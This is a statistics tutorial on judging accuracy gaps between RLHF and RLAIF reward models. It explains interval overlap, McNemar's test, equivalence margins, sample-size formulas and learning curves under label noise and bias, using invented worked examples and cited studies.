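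*On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap* (Schenker and Gentleman, 2001) compares judging by overlap with the usual significance test for large independent samples. It shows that a difference is significant if the intervals don't overlap, but can also be significant if they do. Judging by overlap therefore raises fewer false alarms than the usual test but misses more real differences.

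When two equally wide 95% intervals just touch, the gap is 3.92/√2 = 2.77 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.006. Requiring the intervals to separate is therefore equivalent to testing at about the 0.6% level. If the usual test had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap, this stricter test would have a 51% chance. Many medical researchers have nonetheless treated touching intervals as equivalent to p = 0.05, according to *Inference by Eye* (Cumming and Finch, 2005).

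The accuracy gap at which two 95% intervals stop overlapping is closer to the gap needed for p = 0.05 when the standard errors differ than when they are equal. If one accuracy came from 200 pairs and the other from 2,000, intervals that just touch would give p ≈ 0.014. If one accuracy were known exactly, the two gaps would be the same.

### A seven-point gap on separate test sets

In this invented example, the RLHF model gets 78% of 400 pairs right and the RLAIF model gets 71% of a different 400.

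| | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF accuracy | 78% | 2.07 points | 73.9% to 82.1% |
| RLAIF accuracy | 71% | 2.27 points | 66.6% to 75.4% |
| Accuracy gap | +7 points | 3.07 points | +1.0 to +13.0 points |

The first two intervals overlap by 1.5 points, and the gap would have to reach 8.5 points for them to separate. Yet the gap is 2.3 times its standard error (p ≈ 0.02), and the confidence interval for the gap excludes zero. This calculation requires only the two accuracies and the sizes of the test sets, so there is little reason to judge by overlap when those numbers are available.

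Cumming and Finch offer a rule of thumb for charts that show only error bars. If two intervals overlap by about half the average margin of error or less, the difference between the two independent means has a p-value below 0.05. The margin of error is the distance from an estimate to the end of its interval. The rule works if each group has at least 10 observations and neither margin is more than twice the other. In the example, the overlap is 1.5/4.25 = 0.35 of the average margin, which agrees with the test.

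Wilson intervals extend further on one side than on the other. For such intervals, Cumming (2008), another paper called *Inference by eye*, averages only the two arms that overlap. With Wilson intervals, the example gives 0.36.

Another option is to draw shorter intervals. If the standard errors are equal, intervals that extend 1.96/√2 = 1.39 standard errors to either side touch exactly when p = 0.05. These are 83.4% intervals. In *Contrasting Diversity Values*, MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013) credit the rule of using 83–84% intervals to Payton, Greenstone and Schenker (2003), and test it on lopsided intervals by simulating 48 skewed distributions with 10,000 repetitions each. In almost every case, 84% intervals came closest to matching a 5% test.

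In the example, the 84% intervals are 75.1% to 80.9% and 67.8% to 74.2%, which do not overlap. However, the right level depends on the two standard errors and rises to about 88% when one is three times the other. Readers may also mistake an 84% interval for an ordinary 95% one and think each accuracy is more precise than it is, so a chart that uses shorter intervals needs a clear label.

### When both models rank the same pairs

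Most comparisons of RLHF and RLAIF use the same test set for both models, so the accuracies are not independent. If the set happens to contain many easy pairs, both accuracies rise, and much of that increase cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

The running example, also invented, is a test set of 200 pairs, of which the RLHF model gets 75% right and the RLAIF model 69%. The normal intervals are 69.0% to 81.0% and 62.6% to 75.4%, which overlap by 6.4 points. Treating the accuracies as independent gives the six-point gap a standard error of 4.5 points and a p-value of 0.18.

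But that calculation doesn't account for which pairs each model got right. The columns below, Table A and Table B, show two possible sets of results with the same accuracies.

| Number of pairs | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 130 | 110 |
| Only RLHF right | 20 | 40 |
| Only RLAIF right | 8 | 28 |
| Both models wrong | 42 | 22 |
| RLHF total right | 150 (75%) | 150 (75%) |
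| RLAIF total right | 138 (69%) | 138 (69%) |

In Table A, the models mostly fail on the same pairs. This could easily happen with two reward models that start from the same checkpoint and train on the same responses. In Table B, they often fail on different pairs, perhaps because the human and AI labellers have different preferences.

#### McNemar's test

The standard test for comparing two models on the same preference pairs is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the discordant pairs, those on which exactly one model is right. The other pairs don't affect the gap, because they add the same amount to both models' totals.

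If the models have the same true accuracy, a discordant pair is equally likely to favour either of them, so the number that favour RLHF should behave like the number of heads in fair coin tosses. The exact version of the test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction.

Table A has 28 discordant pairs, and 20 of them favour RLHF. The probability of eight or fewer heads in 28 tosses of a fair coin is 0.018. Doubling it to allow for an equally uneven split the other way gives p ≈ 0.036, so the gap is significant at the 5% level. In Table B the split is 40 to 28. The lead is again 12 pairs, but a lead of that size is more likely to arise by chance in 68 tosses than in 28, and p rises to about 0.18.

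There is also an approximation that needs no binomial calculation. If b is the number of pairs only RLHF gets right and c the number only RLAIF gets right,

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

This gives p-values of about 0.02 for Table A and 0.15 for Table B. The approximate p-values are lower but lead to the same conclusions.

Other tables with the same accuracies give p-values that are even further apart. If the RLAIF model never succeeded where the RLHF model failed, there would be 12 discordant pairs, all favouring RLHF, and p would be 0.0005. If the two models never failed on the same pair, the discordant pairs would split 62 to 50 and p would be about 0.30. All of these tables give the same two overlapping intervals, so the intervals alone cannot show whether the gap is significant. For a lead of 12 pairs, the exact test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if at most 30 of the 200 pairs are discordant.

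Even the result for Table A is fragile. If the reference label is wrong on one of the 20 pairs that favour RLHF, correcting it makes the RLAIF model right and the RLHF model wrong on that pair. The split becomes 19 to 9, and the p-value rises from 0.036 to 0.087. There are only 28 discordant pairs, so a researcher can reread them all to check their labels. To keep the check fair, the researcher shouldn't know which model each pair favours.

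#### A confidence interval for the gap

McNemar's test gives a p-value but not the plausible size of the gap. For that, score each pair as +1 if only RLHF is right, −1 if only RLAIF is right and 0 otherwise. The accuracy gap is the average of these scores, and on n pairs its standard error is

√( [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n )

For Table A, the standard error of the gap is √((0.14 − 0.0036)/200) = 0.026, or 2.6 points. The 95% interval for the gap is 6.0 ± 5.1 points, or +0.9 to +11.1. For Table B it is 6.0 ± 8.0 points, or −2.0 to +14.0. Table A is evidence of a difference, but RLHF's true lead could be as small as about one point or as large as about eleven.

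If several test pairs share a prompt, the clustered standard error also works for the gap. The formula then uses each pair's score instead of its right-or-wrong result, and the gap instead of the accuracy. The basic form of McNemar's test doesn't correct for shared prompts.

Cumming and Finch give a formula that connects the paired interval to the two separate ones:

w² = w₁² + w₂² − 2r × w₁ × w₂

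The separate intervals have margins of error w₁ and w₂, and the gap has margin of error w. The correlation r is high when the models tend to be right on the same pairs. The separate margins are 6.0 and 6.4 points in both tables, but the gap's margin is 5.1 points in Table A, where r is 0.66, and 8.0 points in Table B, where r is 0.16.

Shorter intervals don't solve the problem, because the confidence level that matches a 5% test depends on r. That level is about 58% for Table A and 80% for Table B, and anyone who can calculate it already has enough information to test the gap directly.

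If two normal intervals don't overlap, the paired interval must exclude zero whatever the correlation, because w would be no larger than w₁ + w₂ even if r were −1. So the one-way rule for independent samples also holds for a shared test set, as long as the separate intervals are wide enough to allow for any clusters. Cumming and Finch call separate intervals "irrelevant" to inferences from paired data, which is a good warning about intervals that overlap but slightly too strong for those that don't.

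People often fail to notice that data are paired. Cumming and Finch cite a study in which a large majority of researchers missed statements that the same subjects were measured repeatedly, and read the error bars as if the groups were independent. A caption saying that the reward models share a test set may not prevent the same mistake, but plotting the accuracy gap with its own interval would.

#### Small numbers of discordant pairs

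The normal interval for the gap can be too narrow when few pairs are discordant, even if the test set is moderately large. Suppose that on 50 pairs the RLHF model alone is right five times and the RLAIF model alone never is. The normal interval for the ten-point gap is +1.7 to +18.3 points, which excludes zero, but the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.063. The exact p-value cannot fall below 0.05 with fewer than six discordant pairs, and with exactly six, all must favour the same model.

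Robert Newcombe published an alternative interval for paired proportions in 1998. It takes the distances from each proportion to its Wilson limits and combines them much as the formula above combines margins of error, but with a slightly reduced correlation. Bowyer and colleagues mention his interval for independent samples as a better frequentist method than the normal approximation, though harder to implement.

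They recommend a paired Bayesian method for small test sets. It assigns prior distributions to both accuracies and to the correlation between the models' results, draws 10,000 combinations from those priors, and weights each one by how probable it makes the observed results. The prior favours a positive correlation because a question's difficulty tends to affect both models. In their simulations with up to 100 shared questions, the normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true difference much less often than their stated confidence level.

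A simpler Bayesian calculation puts a uniform prior on the probabilities of the table's four outcomes, which amounts to adding one pair to each cell. For Table A, both this method and Newcombe's give an interval of about +0.8 to +11.2 points, almost the same as the normal interval. On 200 pairs with 28 discordant ones, the choice of method hardly matters as long as the method uses the paired results.

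The Bayesian version also gives the probability that the RLHF model is truly more accurate, about 99% for Table A and 93% for Table B. For Table B, 93% is a more useful summary than "not significant". It is some evidence for RLHF, though not strong, and it depends on the prior.

### Testing the Google study's accuracy gaps

Lee and colleagues do not report how many pairs were discordant for their dialogue reward models, so only an unpaired test is possible. That test also requires assuming a test set size. The table uses either 700 pairs, roughly the size of their test split, or 2,000, roughly all of the original test data.

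| Task | Assumed pairs | Accuracies | Gap and 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 700 | 72.1% and 69.7% | +2.4 (−2.4 to +7.2) | 0.32 |
| Harmless dialogue | 2,000 | 72.1% and 69.7% | +2.4 (−0.4 to +5.2) | 0.09 |
| Helpful dialogue | 700 | 76.0% and 67.8% | +8.2 (+3.5 to +12.9) | 0.0006 |
| Helpful dialogue | 2,000 | 76.0% and 67.8% | +8.2 (+5.4 to +11.0) | below 0.0001 |

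The helpfulness gap is significant at either size. A paired test would be more appropriate because both reward models were scored against the same human preferences, but the gap would still be significant. Even on 700 pairs, with as few shared errors as these accuracies allow, the p-value would be about 0.004.

The harmlessness gap is not significant at either size, but a paired test might find that it is. On 2,000 pairs, the gap would be significant if fewer than about 30% of the pairs were discordant, which seems quite possible for two models with the same starting point and training responses. On 700 pairs, fewer than about 11% would have to be discordant, which is below the 14% in Table A. The published accuracies are therefore not enough to determine whether the harmlessness gap is significant, but the researchers could settle this by releasing the count for each cell of the table.

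Like the intervals for a single accuracy, these tests account only for the uncertainty from which pairs were sampled, not for label errors or variation between training runs.

### When only one method beats the baseline

A similar mistake can occur without any intervals, when a report concludes that one method works and another doesn't because only the first result is significant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators compare each policy with a common baseline on its own set of 200 prompts. The RLHF policy wins 58% of the time, which is significantly above 50% (p ≈ 0.03). The RLAIF policy wins 54% of the time, which is not (p ≈ 0.29). The difference between the win rates is four points with a standard error of five (p ≈ 0.42), so there is little evidence that one method works better than the other.

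Gelman and Stern discuss this error in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). They argue that even a large change in significance can be consistent with no real difference. This goes beyond the familiar complaint that the 5% threshold is arbitrary and leads to opposite verdicts for p-values of 0.049 and 0.051.

Gelman gave a simple example in a 2005 blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is significant, with a p-value of 1.2%, but the second only equals its standard error and is not significant. The difference between them is 15, with a standard error of 14.1, which is far from significant.

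A later post on the same blog, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), compares p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Most researchers would dismiss the first result and consider the second very strong. The corresponding z-scores are 1.28 and 2.81, which differ by 1.53. If the results come from identical, independent experiments, this difference has a standard error of √2, so it is only 1.1 standard errors from zero.

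The remedy is to test the difference between RLHF and RLAIF directly, as Lee and colleagues did for their human evaluations. If both policies are compared with the baseline on the same prompts, the analysis should again be paired, because both are more likely to win on a prompt where the baseline does badly.

### Overlap as a cautious visual check

Schenker and Gentleman still accept the overlap method when the analyst knows its weaknesses and lacks the information for a better test. The analyst might have only a chart with no numbers, or software that produces intervals but no tests. MacGregor-Fors and Payton wanted to solve the software problem for ecologists.

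The method's strictness can also be useful when someone scans a long table for differences. If no true differences existed, nine independent tests at the 5% level would have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.56% for nine. Two equally wide 95% intervals stop overlapping at almost exactly that level, so a reader who counts only the gaps whose intervals don't overlap is making a similar correction.

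So intervals that don't overlap are a reasonable quick sign of a difference, including on a shared test set, but overlapping intervals should be followed up with a proper test. A published comparison can make this possible in very little space by reporting the four counts in Table A, which are enough for McNemar's test and the paired interval. Releasing the result on every pair would be better still, because other researchers could then account for repeated prompts.

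The overlap method reduces only the risk of claiming a difference that doesn't exist. A researcher who hopes to show that RLAIF matches RLHF can succeed too easily with it, especially on a small test set. With 20 pairs, even accuracies of 90% and 65% have overlapping intervals.

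## When no significant difference supports a claim of equality

A non-significant difference supports a claim of equality only if the data also rule out gaps large enough to matter, and 200 test pairs rarely do. It is common to argue that RLHF and RLAIF are equally good because a test found no significant difference between them, but this argument also needs the premise that the test would probably have detected any difference large enough to matter.

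Suppose RLHF truly leads by five points and exactly one of the two models is right on 25% of pairs (invented figures). On 200 pairs, a test at the 5% level has about a 30% chance of detecting this lead (the test's power), so it would miss the lead about 70% of the time. With fewer pairs, it would miss the lead more often.

*Memory Canonicalization* (2026) handles a null result better. The paper compares ways of storing a language model's memories, and one comparison on 172 cases gave a non-significant difference of 0.009. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or more. The paper concludes that an effect too small to detect explains the result at least as well as no effect.

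### Two non-significant results in the Google study

Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between RLHF and RLAIF in their blind ranking of 70 examples. They don't report the scores, but a simpler comparison shows how easily a sample of 70 can miss a real difference. If annotators had picked one summary from each pair and split evenly, the 95% interval for the win rate would run from 38% to 62%. One policy would need at least 44 wins out of 70 for a significant result. If annotators truly preferred one policy's summaries 60% of the time, the test would detect that preference only about 36% of the time. Lee and colleagues rightly call for a more systematic analysis.

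The three-point difference between the RLAIF policies trained with the large and small labellers has a p-value of 0.07, which implies a standard error of about 1.7 points and a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +6.2. The data are compatible with no benefit from the larger labeller, but also with a benefit of six points, so it would be wrong to cite this result as evidence that labeller size doesn't matter. Lee and colleagues conclude only that a small labeller can improve on the baseline, which their result shows.

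Their main claim of parity has better support. They call the RLHF and RLAIF policies "equally preferred" and explain in a footnote that the win rate was not significantly different from 50%. By that definition, a small enough evaluation could make almost any two policies equally preferred, but this one was fairly large. If it had about 1,500 ratings, as the p-value of 0.07 suggests, the 50% win rate on summarization has a 90% interval of about 48% to 52%. Treating the three ratings of each prompt as one widens the interval to 46% to 54%. Either interval rules out a true win rate more than five points from 50%, although the ban on ties may have pulled the result towards 50%. The intervals around the length-adjusted win rate of 47% would not rule out a gap that large.

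### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the gap is large and asks whether the data can reject it. The researcher first chooses an equivalence margin m, the largest gap that would make no practical difference. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), then checks whether the data reject both a gap of −m or lower and a gap of +m or higher:

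(gap + m) / SE > 1.645 and (m − gap) / SE > 1.645

SE is the standard error of the gap, and each test has a 5% error rate. The true gap can't be beyond both limits at once, so requiring both tests to pass keeps the overall error rate at 5%. Both tests pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −m and +m. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports the larger of the two p-values, as is usual.

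In Table B, RLHF led by six points with 68 discordant pairs, and the 90% interval for its lead is −0.7 to +12.7 points. With a three-point margin, the one-sided p-value is 0.014 for the test against an RLAIF lead of at least three points and 0.77 for the test against an RLHF lead of at least three points. The data rule out an RLAIF lead of that size but not an RLHF lead, so they establish neither a difference nor equivalence. The table below compares this result with Table A, which had the same gap but only 28 discordant pairs, and with two larger invented test sets in which 25% of pairs are discordant.

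| Result | 90% interval for the gap | Significant difference at 5%? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table A: 200 pairs, gap +6 | +1.7 to +10.3 | Yes | No |
| Table B: 200 pairs, gap +6 | −0.7 to +12.7 | No | No |
| 2,400 pairs, gap +0.5 | −1.2 to +2.2 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 pairs, gap +1.5 | +0.7 to +2.3 | Yes | Yes |

The last row is consistent, since a large test set can show that a gap is both real and small. For example, in *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, McNemar's test showed that four models did better in one language than in the other, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, and all four models passed an equivalence test with a ten-point margin.

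Inconclusive results like those in Table B are common. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 published comparisons between language models and their compressed versions. Of the 1,398 comparisons involving older models, 69% showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within two points. The share was 78% among the 309 comparisons involving newer models.

Because AI labels are cheaper, a developer deciding whether to switch to them may only need to show that RLAIF is not worse than RLHF by more than the margin, rather than that the two are equivalent. This non-inferiority test uses only the second of the two conditions above, that the upper end of the 90% interval for the gap is below m. The result in Table B fails this test too, because its interval reaches 12.7. The two tests can also disagree. In the Google study, RLAIF's harmless rate was significantly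 higher, by 12 points, which is enough for non-inferiority, but the policies are clearly not equivalent within three points.

### Choosing the margin

Researchers should base the margin on the decision that the comparison will inform, and fix it before seeing the results. They often skip this step. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with a numerical margin set in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible".

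The choice of margin can decide whether two models count as equivalent. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of model designs and found five pairs equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the training loss, but all ten with a margin of 0.03. Reporting results at several margins, as that paper does, at least lets readers apply their own standard.

Recent papers justify their margins in several ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of five points because the gaps between its groups of models are 30 to 48 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses three points on a 100-point scale, which is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than the typical disagreement between annotators. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares its margin with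 a rule of thumb that treats half a standard deviation as practically significant.

Rules based on the standard deviation don't work for preference accuracy. Each pair is scored as right or wrong, and at 75% accuracy those scores have a standard deviation of about 43 percentage points. Half a standard deviation is about 22 points, and even 0.2 standard deviations is nearly 9 points, which is larger than any of the three main accuracy gaps in the Google study.

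A better way to set the margin is to ask what loss of accuracy would noticeably worsen the trained policy. For summarization, Lee and colleagues found an accuracy gap of 5.1 points but no clear difference in human preference, which might justify a margin as wide as five points. I would choose three points, because the evidence linking accuracy to policy quality comes from very few experiments. Three points is also close to the 2.8-point drop that OpenAI's researchers saw when they tested reward models on unfamiliar annotators. With a much smaller margin, we would treat a gap as important even though a change of annotators could produce it. This is a judgement, and a team working on safety might reasonably choose one point.

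An equivalence margin can also be too wide to support a claim of equality. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports equivalence within five points from three runs per condition, but it also treats a five-point difference as meaningful. The paper acknowledges that its result is therefore compatible with an effect of that size.

Random errors in the reference labels shrink the measured gap, so the margin must shrink too. If 14.6% of labels are wrong, ruling out true gaps of three points requires a margin of 2.1 points on the measured gap, which doubles the number of pairs needed.

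A researcher who didn't set a margin in advance can still report the smallest margin that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this to avoid choosing one. For Table B, this margin is 12.7 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns that such a figure only rules out larger effects and is not a finding of equivalence. A fair summary of Table B is that RLHF's lead is probably below 12.7 points. Describing the methods as "equivalent within 12.7 points" would overstate a weak result.

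### How many pairs are needed

The number of test pairs needed to detect a gap depends on the share of pairs that are discordant. If d is that share and g is the true gap, both as proportions, the number needed for 80% power at the 5% level is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, tested this formula by drawing samples of the recommended size from real benchmark results. In three comparisons between models, McNemar's test detected the difference 80% to 83% of the time.

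To show equivalence when the true gap is zero, the formula is

N = (1.645 + 1.28)² × d / m²

The 1.28 replaces 0.84 because the estimate can miss the margin on either side, so 80% power allows only a 10% chance of failure on each. A non-inferiority test can miss on only one side, so it keeps the 0.84. The table gives the number of pairs at three levels of disagreement. The first and last levels match Tables A and B.

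| Aim, with 80% power | 14% discordant | 25% discordant | 34% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a 5-point gap | 430 | 780 | 1,060 |
| Detect a 2-point gap | 2,740 | 4,900 | 6,660 |
| Show non-inferiority within 3 points | 960 | 1,720 | 2,340 |
| Show equivalence within 3 points | 1,330 | 2,380 | 3,240 |

The last two rows assume that the models are exactly equal. If RLHF truly leads by one point and 25% of pairs are discordant, showing either non-inferiority or equivalence within three points takes about 3,860 pairs, because the test must distinguish a one-point gap from a three-point gap.

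Equivalence within three points is very hard to show with 200 pairs. Even if the models scored exactly the same, the 90% confidence interval would fit inside that margin only if they disagreed on at most 12 pairs. If they disagreed on 25% of pairs, the smallest true gap that 200 pairs could detect with 80% power would be just under ten points.

Two published shortcuts give sample sizes that are too low. Singh's equivalence tables use 0.84 where the formula above uses 1.28. With a three-point margin and 25% discordant pairs, this gives about 1,720 pairs, which is correct for a non-inferiority test but gives an equivalence test only 60% power. Kotawala describes the other mistake, taking the sample size from a calculator for independent groups and reducing it for the correlation between the models. With three of the five tools he checked, this gives half the correct number, for example 515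 instead of 1,028.

The required number of questions rises further when the questions are related. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, two models were 6.6 points apart on a general-knowledge test, and the formula for independent questions gave a requirement of 432. The gap varied so much between subjects that the requirement rose to 13,621 when he treated each subject as a cluster.

Researchers can report the smallest difference their test set can detect. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical tests for language models, lists this figure for each test, such as 0.008 for one and 0.087 for another. It is more useful than power calculated from the measured gap, because that calculation adds no information beyond the p-value. Kotawala shows that a result just significant at the 5% level comes from about half the sample needed for 80% power. If the true gap equaled the measured one, a repeat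 with the same sample size would reach significance only about half the time.

### Why small tests exaggerate the gaps they find

A gap that reaches significance on a small test set is probably an overestimate. Only large estimates can reach significance with so few examples, so when the true gap is small, the significant results come from samples that happened to exaggerate it.

As an invented example, suppose RLHF truly leads RLAIF by three points, and 25% of 200 test pairs are discordant. The measured gap must reach about seven points to be significant, which happens in roughly 14% of such test sets. Among these significant results, the measured gap averages nearly nine points, almost three times the true gap, and about one in 50 wrongly favors RLAIF.

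Table A may have the same problem. With 28 discordant pairs, the smallest lead that is significant under the exact McNemar test is six points. If the true lead is only three points, any significant lead observed with that many discordant pairs must be at least twice the true one.

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates what a real evaluation with 60 tasks could detect. An exact test needs at least six discordant tasks, so the smallest improvement that could be significant is ten points. A true improvement of five points would be detected 7.9% of the time, and the measured improvement would then be at least twice the true one. The paper calculates that 157 tasks would give 80% power. That is far fewer than the 780 pairs in the table above, because the calculation assumes that the change never causes a previously successful task to fail.

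If researchers publish significant gaps more readily than non-significant ones, the average published gap will be too high even if every calculation is correct. Researchers choosing a sample size for a new study should therefore not assume that the gap from an earlier small study is accurate.

### Testing many tasks or prompts

Correcting for the false alarms that come from running many tests makes real gaps harder to detect. A Bonferroni correction for three tasks raises the number of pairs needed to detect a five-point gap from 780 to about 1,040 per task. For 40 comparisons, as Kotawala reports, the correction more than doubles the number.

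Correcting for every pairwise comparison can make differences much harder to detect when a study compares many models. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares 37 language models on simulated survey answers. With 100 observations, the correction raises the smallest detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. A paper that tests many models on few items and finds almost no significant differences may have had little chance of finding them.

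An alternative is to combine the tasks in one test. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to do this. Pooling all the discordant pairs works best when a gap appears across most tasks, while testing the largest gap works best when only one task is affected. Fisher's method, which combines the tasks' p-values, falls between the other two. Reporting a difference whenever any of the three methods finds one could raise the error rate to 15%, although it was usually lower in the paper's simulations.

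Pooling tasks is risky for a claim of equality because opposite gaps can cancel. If RLHF leads by four points on one task and RLAIF leads by four on another with as many pairs, the pooled gap is zero. Claiming that the methods are equivalent on every task requires a separate equivalence test on each. Because every test must pass, no correction for multiple tests is needed, but more data is. With 80% power on each of three independent tasks, the chance of passing all three is only 51%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,300 pairs per task at 25% discordance, compared with 2,380 for one task.

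Trying many labelling prompts causes a different problem if the researcher picks the best one by its test score. Suppose ten prompts each produce a reward model with a true accuracy of 75%, and each model is tested on its own 200 pairs. The best will score nearly 80% on average. Using the same pairs for all ten makes the bias smaller but doesn't remove it. Choosing the RLAIF model this way could hide a real gap between RLAIF and RLHF. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their prompts on training data.

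### The probability that the gap is small

A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that the gap lies within the margin. The method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for comparing two models produces thousands of plausible values for the gap, and the share between −3 and +3 points is the probability that the models are equivalent within a three-point margin. This probability is easier to interpret than a pair of p-values, but it depends heavily on the prior when the test set is small.

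The table shows this for Table B and for the invented result of 2,400 pairs with a gap of 0.5 points. The first prior is uniform over the four possible outcomes for each pair. The others assume the gap follows a normal distribution centred on zero.

| Prior | Probability of a gap within 3 points before the data | After Table B | After 2,400 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the four outcomes | 9% | 22% | 99% |
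| Normal, standard deviation of 4 points | 55% | 49% | 99% |
| Normal, standard deviation of 2 points | 87% | 84% | over 99% |

The uniform prior is strongly biased against equivalence because it treats gaps of 30 or 40 points as quite plausible. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors for each model's accuracy so that the data determine the result, but these priors give a gap within three points a probability of only about 6%. The narrowest prior in the table is biased towards equivalence. It gives Table B an 84% probability of equivalence, but that probability was almost as high before the test.

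Past results can help in choosing a prior. Two of the three main accuracy gaps in the Google study were above four points, so a prior that makes such gaps very unlikely would be hard to defend. A researcher with only 200 pairs should report the probability that the models are equivalent under several reasonable priors. If it ranges from 22% to 84%, the test set is too small to settle the question.

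## How training data and training runs change the gap

A comparison that "used more data" may have used more test pairs, which narrow the confidence interval around the accuracy gap, or more training pairs, which change the gap itself and can even change which method leads. With the proportions in Table A, going from 200 test pairs to 2,000 would cut the margin of error from 5.1 points to 1.6, but it would still be the gap between two reward models trained on one particular number of labels. The Google study's main results use one training-set size for each task, so they don't show the gap at 1,000 training pairs or at a million.

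### Noise and bias in the training labels

According to a rule of thumb in Lambert's textbook, human preference labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. As with test labels, noise means random errors and bias means consistent habits.

More training data averages out noise but not bias, so noise mainly slows the rise in accuracy as labels are added, while bias limits how high accuracy can go. Suppose 70% of careful people would prefer response A, and random slips flip 14.6% of the labels. About 64% of the labels still favour A, so a reward model trained on enough similar pairs learns to rank A first. If a biased labeller picks A only 40% of the time on such pairs, the reward model learns to rank B first, and ten times as many labels only reinforce that ranking.

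Human labellers can share biases too. They have habits in common, and Anthropic's instructions to its crowdworkers seem to have rewarded evasive answers. AI labels can also be noisy. The smallest labeller in the Google study often chose the same position after the two responses were swapped. If the order is random, this position bias adds noise to the reward model's training data, because the errors are unrelated to the responses' content.

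An agreement rate alone can't show how much of the disagreement between AI and human labels comes from AI errors and how much from human ones. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to relabel 155,577 response pairs that users had voted on in Arena, a platform for comparing language models. Gemini's labels matched 68.1% of the votes. If 14.6% of the votes were random errors, Gemini would be wrong on about 24% of pairs, but if 30% were, it would be wrong on only about 5%.

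### Learning curves at equal counts

Two invented learning curves show what the rule of thumb would imply. They give preference accuracy after training on n labels:

human labels: 0.80 − 1.6 × n^(−0.35)

AI labels: 0.74 − 0.6 × n^(−0.35)

The first number in each formula is the ceiling that accuracy approaches as n grows, and it is lower for AI labels because of their bias. The second number determines how far accuracy falls below that ceiling, and it is larger for human labels because of their noise. Each tenfold increase in labels cuts this shortfall by about 55%.

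| Labels from each source | Human-trained accuracy | AI-trained accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 65.7% | 68.7% | about −3 |
| 10,000 | 73.6% | 71.6% | about +2 |
| 100,000 | 77.2% | 72.9% | about +4 |

The curves cross at about 3,100 labels. A team that trained on 1,000 labels and another that trained on 100,000 could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. The gap keeps growing towards six points, the difference between the ceilings. (The formulas are meaningless below about 120 labels, where the human curve falls under 50%.)

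The point where the curves cross depends heavily on the assumed noise. In these curves, a human-trained model needs about 16 times as many labels as an AI-trained one to come equally close to its own ceiling. By the same reasoning as for test labels, random errors on 14.6% of labels would only about double the number needed. If that were the only difference in how fast the two models learn, the 1.6 in the human formula would be about 0.76, and RLHF would already lead by about 4.5 points at 1,000 labels. RLAIF could therefore lead early, but the rule of thumb alone doesn't imply that it would.

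### The same curves at equal budgets

Comparing RLAIF and RLHF with the same number of labels doesn't show which does better for the same spending on labels, because human and AI labels differ in price. Lee and colleagues estimated that a summarization label cost $0.67 from a person and $0.06 from a model.

Those prices are historical. The current price of an AI label depends on the length of the prompt, the length of the labeller's output and the provider's price per token, the unit of text used for billing. If each query used 1,000 input tokens at $1 per million and 200 output tokens at $5 per million (invented figures), asking twice, once in each order, would cost $0.004. An AI label would cost more if the labeller reasoned at length, and a human label would cost more if an expert had to check facts or run code. The table compares the historical prices with assumed round figures of $1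 and $0.01.

| Budget | Human and AI labels at $0.67 and $0.06 | Gap | Human and AI labels at $1 and $0.01 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,500 and 16,700 | −4 | 1,000 and 100,000 | −7 |
| $10,000 | 14,900 and 167,000 | +1 | 10,000 and 1 million | 0 |
| $100,000 | 149,000 and 1.7 million | +4 | 100,000 and 10 million | +3 |

With $1,000 and the round prices, AI feedback leads by about seven points, although on the same curves it trails by four points when both sides have 100,000 labels. Most of that lead comes from the shortage of human labels, because extra AI labels add little. Cutting the AI price from six cents to one buys six times as many labels for $1,000, but raises the accuracy of the model trained on them only from 72.0% to 72.9%.

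Under these curves, about 11,900 human labels are enough to take the human-trained model past 74%, the ceiling for any number of AI labels. Beyond that point, making AI labels cheaper doesn't help unless they are also less biased. The table includes only labelling costs, and adding the cost of generating and training on ten million pairs would weaken the case for AI labels.

### Measured results at different sizes

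In the largest experiment on data size, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained eight reward models on the 26 million that passed their quality checks. People labelled a small part of the data under a strict protocol. Language models labelled more of it, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples in their prompts, and automatic checks then filtered the rest.

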